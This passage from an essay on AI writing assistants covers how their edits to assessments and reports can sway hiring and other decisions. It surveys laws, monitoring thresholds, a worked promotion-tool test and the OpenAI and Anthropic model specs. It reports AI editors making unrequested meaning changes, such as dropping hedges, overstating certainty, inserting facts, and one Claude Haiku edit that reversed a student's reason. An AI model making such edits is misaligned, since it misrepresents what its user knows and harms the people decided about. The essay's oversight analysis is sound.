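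California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, are broader. They apply the state's ordinary ban on discrimination to systems that make an employment decision or help a person make one. They exclude word processors and spellcheckers that don't make such decisions themselves, but it's unclear whether an assistant that rewrites whole sentences is similar enough to a spellchecker to be excluded. If the assistant softened criticism of men but not of women, a rejected woman could have a claim whatever the seller had intended. The rule covers only discriminatory effects, so it doesn't help a candidate who loses because of an edit that could have helped or hurt anyone.

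Colorado's 2024 law used a more general test. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, meaning that it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. On a literal reading, an edit that removed a doubt about a borderline candidate could have qualified. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The new law, due to apply from 2027, is narrower and covers technology that materially influences such decisions. Its wording is close to the EU's, and no court has yet decided how much influence is material.

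The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. When a solely automated decision is significant, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Parliament left the word "meaningful" largely undefined. A manager who checks an AI draft against the file and corrects it before signing is clearly involved, but one who signs forty drafts in ten minutes probably isn't.

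| Law | Test | Who has to show what | Could a pure edit cross the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No material influence on the outcome | The provider documents why the exception applies | Not by its stated purpose, but arguably if it changes someone's position |
| GDPR after *SCHUFA* | Decision based solely on automated processing, including a score on which another party "draws strongly" | The organisation must be able to show that it complied | Very unlikely |
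| New York City | "Substantially assist or replace" human discretion | The employer obtains and publishes a bias audit | No, because an edit isn't a score, classification or recommendation |
| California privacy rules | Replace or substantially replace human decision making | The business must be able to point to real human review | Very unlikely |
| California employment rules | Make or facilitate an employment decision | The worker shows discrimination, and the employer can cite its testing for bias | Possibly, if the edits disadvantage a protected group |
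| Colorado's replacement law | Materially influence an important decision | The state's attorney general enforces it | Uncertain |
| United Kingdom | No "meaningful human involvement" | The organisation must be able to show that it complied | Very unlikely, unless the person approves a rewritten text unread |

Most of these laws focus on automated output that replaces a person's judgment, such as a score used instead of reading the file. When an AI only edits, the person makes a judgment and the AI then changes how it reads. The EU's exception is the only one of these rules written for that situation, and it relies on the provider's own assessment.

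The rejected finalist in the story would have trouble starting a challenge to the edit. New York's notice requirement wouldn't apply, and the EU's duty to inform people about high-risk systems doesn't cover an exempt proofreading tool. She would receive an ordinary rejection. If she asked for her own file, as data protection law generally allows, she would find nothing wrong with it, because the sentence that lost her the job was in someone else's file.

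## Choosing thresholds and monitoring them

The finalist can't find the edit that led to her rejection, so the employer, a regulator or the company that makes the tool has to look for it. Whoever looks should decide beforehand which results would make them act, because a bad result is easy to excuse once it has come in.

### Four possible triggers

The simplest rule is to act whenever AI changes what a text claims. This needs only the original, the AI's version and a few careful readers, and it can catch a problem before a committee relies on the text. The rule works better for a single document, where the response is to ask the writer which version they meant, than for a whole tool. Nearly every tool would fail it, as would most human copy editors, because any large sample of edits is likely to contain at least one such change. To judge a tool, the overseer needs to know how often it changes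 claims, preferably alongside the rate for human editors.

An overseer could instead act when the AI shifts outcomes by a lot compared with how much committees disagree with each other. People already live with the luck of which committee reads their file, so an AI that adds much less variation may seem tolerable. But this standard rewards carelessness, because it allows the AI more influence where committees disagree on 40% of cases than where they disagree on 10%. Bad luck with one committee may also be offset by good luck with the next, while an edit that favours confident writers can favour them everywhere. Shifts that consistently favour one group therefore need a separate, much lower limit.

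Some large shifts in outcomes are improvements. The simple writing tool on the freelance marketplace raised hires by 8% with no sign that employers were disappointed. A shift should prompt a check on whether decisions got better before anyone considers a ban.

Seeded-error tests measure the signer, not the tool, and they can reveal a failure before it harms anyone. They raise a false alarm when the tool is so reliable that skipping the check is sensible, and they miss slanted suggestions that contain no error, like those in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments.

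Someone can find out without statistics whether AI chose the criteria or the facts, by tracing where the rubric, the interview questions and the contents of the file came from. This check would have flagged the rubric that Gemini wrote for the recruitment director, which an outcome test could hardly have detected. But it would have missed the edit in the hiring story, because the AI kept every fact the manager had chosen.

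| Trigger | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any meaning change | Writers lose help with language because of harmless rewording | A suggested score sways a decision and leaves the text alone | Originals and edits, compared blind |
| Outcome shift that is large compared with human noise | An employer drops a tool that improved its decisions | A small one-way shift affects many people | Randomised decisions, often thousands |
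| Failure to catch seeded errors | People spend hours checking a tool that is nearly always right | Signers approve slanted text that contains no error | About 90 planted errors or more, plus unaltered items |
| Control over criteria or facts | Staff rewrite a rubric that was already good | An edit changes what the facts seem to prove | Records of who wrote the rubric and selected the facts |

Institutions can afford to compare texts and trace criteria for every tool. Outcome experiments are expensive, so most institutions will have to reserve them for the tools used in their most serious decisions.

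### Why no single percentage works

Suppose that comparing a text with its edited version costs *C* minutes, that a meaning change alters the outcome with probability *s*, and that a wrong outcome does harm equivalent to *H* minutes of lost time. If the comparison always catches the change, checking every text is worthwhile when the rate of meaning changes is above

*C* / (*sH*).

For example, an edit to a job advertisement might turn "preferred" into "required". Checking the edit takes 5 minutes. If one such change in ten forces the employer to advertise again, which takes 20 hours (1,200 minutes), the threshold is 5 / (0.1 × 1,200), or about 4%.

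An edit to a report for a sentencing judge might turn "some risk of reoffending" into "a risk of reoffending". Checking takes 30 minutes, and perhaps only one such change in a hundred adds a year to the sentence. A year is 525,600 minutes, so the threshold is 30 / (0.01 × 525,600), or about 0.6%. This assumes that an hour in prison is no worse than an hour of wasted office work. Anyone who thinks it is ten times worse should check when the rate of such changes is above 0.06%, which in practice means checking every report.

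All these inputs are guesses, and the one for the advertisement may be too relaxed, because a rate per text doesn't show how many people each text affects. An employer can correct an advertisement the same afternoon, but a few thousand people may have read it by then, and qualified people who saw "required" and gave up won't complain.

Percentages of outcomes are just as hard to interpret. A shift of 2 points is modest when half of all candidates pass, but when an employer hires 3% of applicants, a shift to 5% raises each applicant's chances by two-thirds. For prison sentences, an overseer would have to measure time instead of counting passes and fails, and 2% of a five-year sentence is about five weeks.

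### A company tests its polishing tool

Suppose a company's managers write 6,000 staff assessments a year, which a committee uses to decide on promotions. The company buys a tool that polishes the text. Before testing it, managers, the personnel department and a staff representative agree on four limits.

| Measure | Limit set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning changes in 300 edits | No more than 2 points above a human copy editor | 8%, compared with 3% for the copy editor |
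| Shift in promotion decisions on 400 closed files | No more than 5 points either way | Up 3 points, from 41% to 44% |
| Seeded errors that managers catch | At least 70% | 27 of 60, or 45% |
| Criteria and facts | The tool adds neither | 14% of assessments use a "strength to mention" that the tool took from sales data |

They also agree on how much evidence each response requires. If a response causes little disruption, it is enough for the best estimate to be over the limit, but for a disruptive response, such as dropping the tool, the whole confidence interval must be over the limit.

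The gap in meaning changes is 5 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 9. The true gap could be under the limit, but the company restricts the tool's edits anyway because doing so has little downside. The tool had made the manager sound more certain in 17 of the 24 altered assessments, so it may now correct only grammar and spelling, and it leaves a comment where it would have removed a hedge.

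The seeded-error result is much clearer, since its interval runs from about 33% to 58%. The company starts showing managers the original beside the edit. It also has them record a one-line rating before they open the tool, and the committee receives that rating with the text. (Only a random half of the managers record a rating until the company has compared the two groups.)

Asking users to approve every change could make them less careful. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions can lead users to approve everything automatically. A manager who has to accept forty comma changes will probably accept the next change without reading it. So the tool should apply comma changes without asking and seek approval only for changes to conclusions, hedges, conditions and reasons.

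The outcome test is mostly inconclusive. Human noise on these files is 22%, and the 3-point rise is within the limit. But the interval for that rise runs from about −2 to 8 points, so the tool may have had no effect or an effect that exceeds the limit. Testing whether a 3-point shift is real would take about 2,100 files, each read by two people. The company can't spare the readers, and it sends its counts to a regulator that collects them from many employers.

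The "strengths to mention" need a different response, because here the tool selects the facts. No interval is necessary, since the feature either selects facts or it doesn't. The company switches it off and treats it as a decision system. Before turning it on again, the company tests it as it would test a scoring tool, tells staff about it and gets advice on its legal status.

Six months later, managers catch 44 of 60 new planted errors, or 73%. They pass, though the lower end of the interval is still 61%. The company should count this test whatever the result. If managers' true catch rate were exactly at the limit, they would pass each test about half the time, and a company that kept retesting until they passed would have about a seven in eight chance of getting a pass within three tests.

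### Adding up results from many employers

If AI help raises the pass rate by 2 points across 100,000 candidates, about 2,000 more of them pass. An employer with 500 candidates is very unlikely to detect an effect of that size. Suppose it uses the tool on a random half of them, and about half of all candidates pass. The margin of error is then nearly 9 points either way, and the employer has about a 7% chance of a statistically significant result, compared with 5% if the tool had no effect. Any significant estimate will be more than four times too large, and may be in the wrong direction.

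About 40 employers of that size could detect the shift together. With 200 employers and 100,000 cases, the margin of error falls to about 0.6 points. They would need to share only how many people passed with and without the tool, which model and version it used, and what instructions it had, not the files themselves.

Employers may withhold embarrassing results from the pool, so they should sign up before they run the test. Opposite shifts at different firms can also cancel out, as the judge's did in the bail trial. Where the number of jobs is fixed, the overall pass rate can't change, even if the tool changes who gets hired. The overseer then has to group candidates by whether the edits made their assessments firmer or weaker.

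### When everyone uses the same model

Suppose a well-qualified person applies to five employers, each of which would wrongly reject such a person one time in five. If the employers make their mistakes independently, all five will reject the candidate about once in 3,000. If they all use one model and so make the same mistakes about the same people, this could happen as often as one time in five.

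Each employer has the same 20% error rate in both cases, so monitoring a single employer would not reveal the difference. An overseer could detect it by running the same test files through many institutions' tools and checking whether they change the same files. The overseer would also have to ask which model each product uses, because five products from five vendors may all run on the same one.

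Real cases will usually fall between these extremes, since interviews and references differ between employers. But the possibility is a reason to set a lower limit for a model that thousands of institutions use than for one that a single firm uses. Sharing a model also limits what a pool can establish, because two hundred employers using one model provide a lot of evidence about that model and hardly any about others.

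### Testing again after an update

A test result describes the model as it was on the day of the test, and the model may have changed since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company gave GPT-5.2 Instant new background instructions to make its default personality more conversational. The name stayed the same, so a manager who pasted assessments into ChatGPT would have had no obvious sign that the editor had changed. In February, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT, though not from the API that companies use to build their own tools. In July, it began to introduce GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT.

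When a new version of the tool comes out, an employer can start with a short check instead of repeating every test. It runs the new version on a private set of a few hundred original assessments and compares each edited text with its original, claim by claim. If the edits change the meaning more or less often than before, the slower tests are worth repeating. The employer can run the same check after changing its own instructions to the tool.

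Since some updates arrive unannounced, it also helps to check a small sample routinely. Suppose edits normally change the meaning 3% of the time. The employer reads 50 edits a month and raises an alarm if four or more change the meaning. If an update pushes the rate up to 10%, the alarm has about a 75% chance of sounding in the first month. Even if the rate hasn't changed, it will sound about one month in 16. Lowering the threshold to three would catch more updates but produce a false alarm nearly one month in five, and people stop responding to an alarm that is false so often.

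### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The companies that train the models could prevent some of these problems, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules that bear on editing.

OpenAI's 2025 text has the more exact standard. When a user asks a model to transform a text, for example by translating or reformatting it, the model should not change anything the user didn't ask it to change. In a conversation, it may point out other changes that are warranted. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for type labels in code that seems to contain a bug. The model should add the labels and mention the bug without fixing it. By that standard, a model that polishes the manager's sentence should keep "probably" and could add a comment about it.

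OpenAI wants the model to comply without comment when a developer's instructions ask for the output alone. A company that builds a polishing tool will often ask for just the edited text, because the software pastes it straight into a form. This also turns off warnings that might have helped the company's managers, so the tool needs a separate place for comments.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment". It may help people reflect, but must not treat its prediction of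 what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A model would break this rule if it changed "could probably lead a team" to "is ready to lead a team" because it expected the manager to come round to that view.

The new text also covers what a model remembers about its user. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and that it should disclose an assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive. So if a manager once asked for a bolder cover letter, the model shouldn't make the manager's staff assessments bolder too.

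Mowshowitz compared the new text with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so it matters less whether the 2025 rule on transforming text survives word for word. But he also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Polishing is a difficult case because OpenAI wants models to look beyond the literal instruction to what the person is trying to achieve, and a manager who asks for polish may want to sound sure. Granting that wish can conflict with representing what the manager knows accurately.

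Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so making substantive edits to the content would read the request too liberally. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules. An overseer can test compliance with a rule against unrequested changes more easily than good character, but a model can fail under either approach, and the test is the same comparison of texts.

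Both companies' documents describe aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the aims it set (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Claude Haiku made the grammar edit that reversed a student's reason, and that edit would count as a mistake under either company's rules.

### What developers could track

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gave early results on how well the company's models followed the spec. An employer can't learn from an overall score like this how often a model deletes a "probably". The most useful published rates still come from research papers, such as those by Belem and colleagues and Abdulhai and colleagues, but they cover models that developers have since replaced.

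*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked at a broader problem. It used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand and were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. Some users had Claude write entire value-laden messages and then seemed to send them unchanged. Users gave better ratings to conversations with more potential for such distortion, so customer satisfaction is a poor safeguard.

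The study shows that a developer can monitor influence across a huge number of conversations without an employer's help. But it measured only the potential for harm visible in the conversations, not what happened afterwards. Its method would also probably not flag the edit in the hiring story. The manager pastes in one sentence, asks for polish and leaves satisfied, so nothing in the exchange looks like a loss of control, and the person who lost the job wasn't part of it.

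| Trigger | What a developer could track | What only the institution can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning change | How often each model version alters claims when users ask only for polish | Which version the person submitted, and what they had meant |
| Outcome shift | Almost nothing | Decisions with and without the tool, and human noise |
| Seeded errors | Results from studies with consenting volunteers | How its own signers perform with their usual files and deadlines |
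| Criteria and facts | How often users ask for rubrics, rankings or facts to include | Whether anyone used them, and who had the final say |

Meaning change is the only trigger that developers could largely monitor for employers, since they can compare a model's input with its output. Before releasing each new version, they could measure how often it changes the meaning of hesitant and clumsy texts under instructions people really use, such as "polish this", and publish the rate. This would take far less work than having thousands of employers run the same comparison. Employers would still have to test their own instructions, and only they can find out whether the changes affected who was hired.
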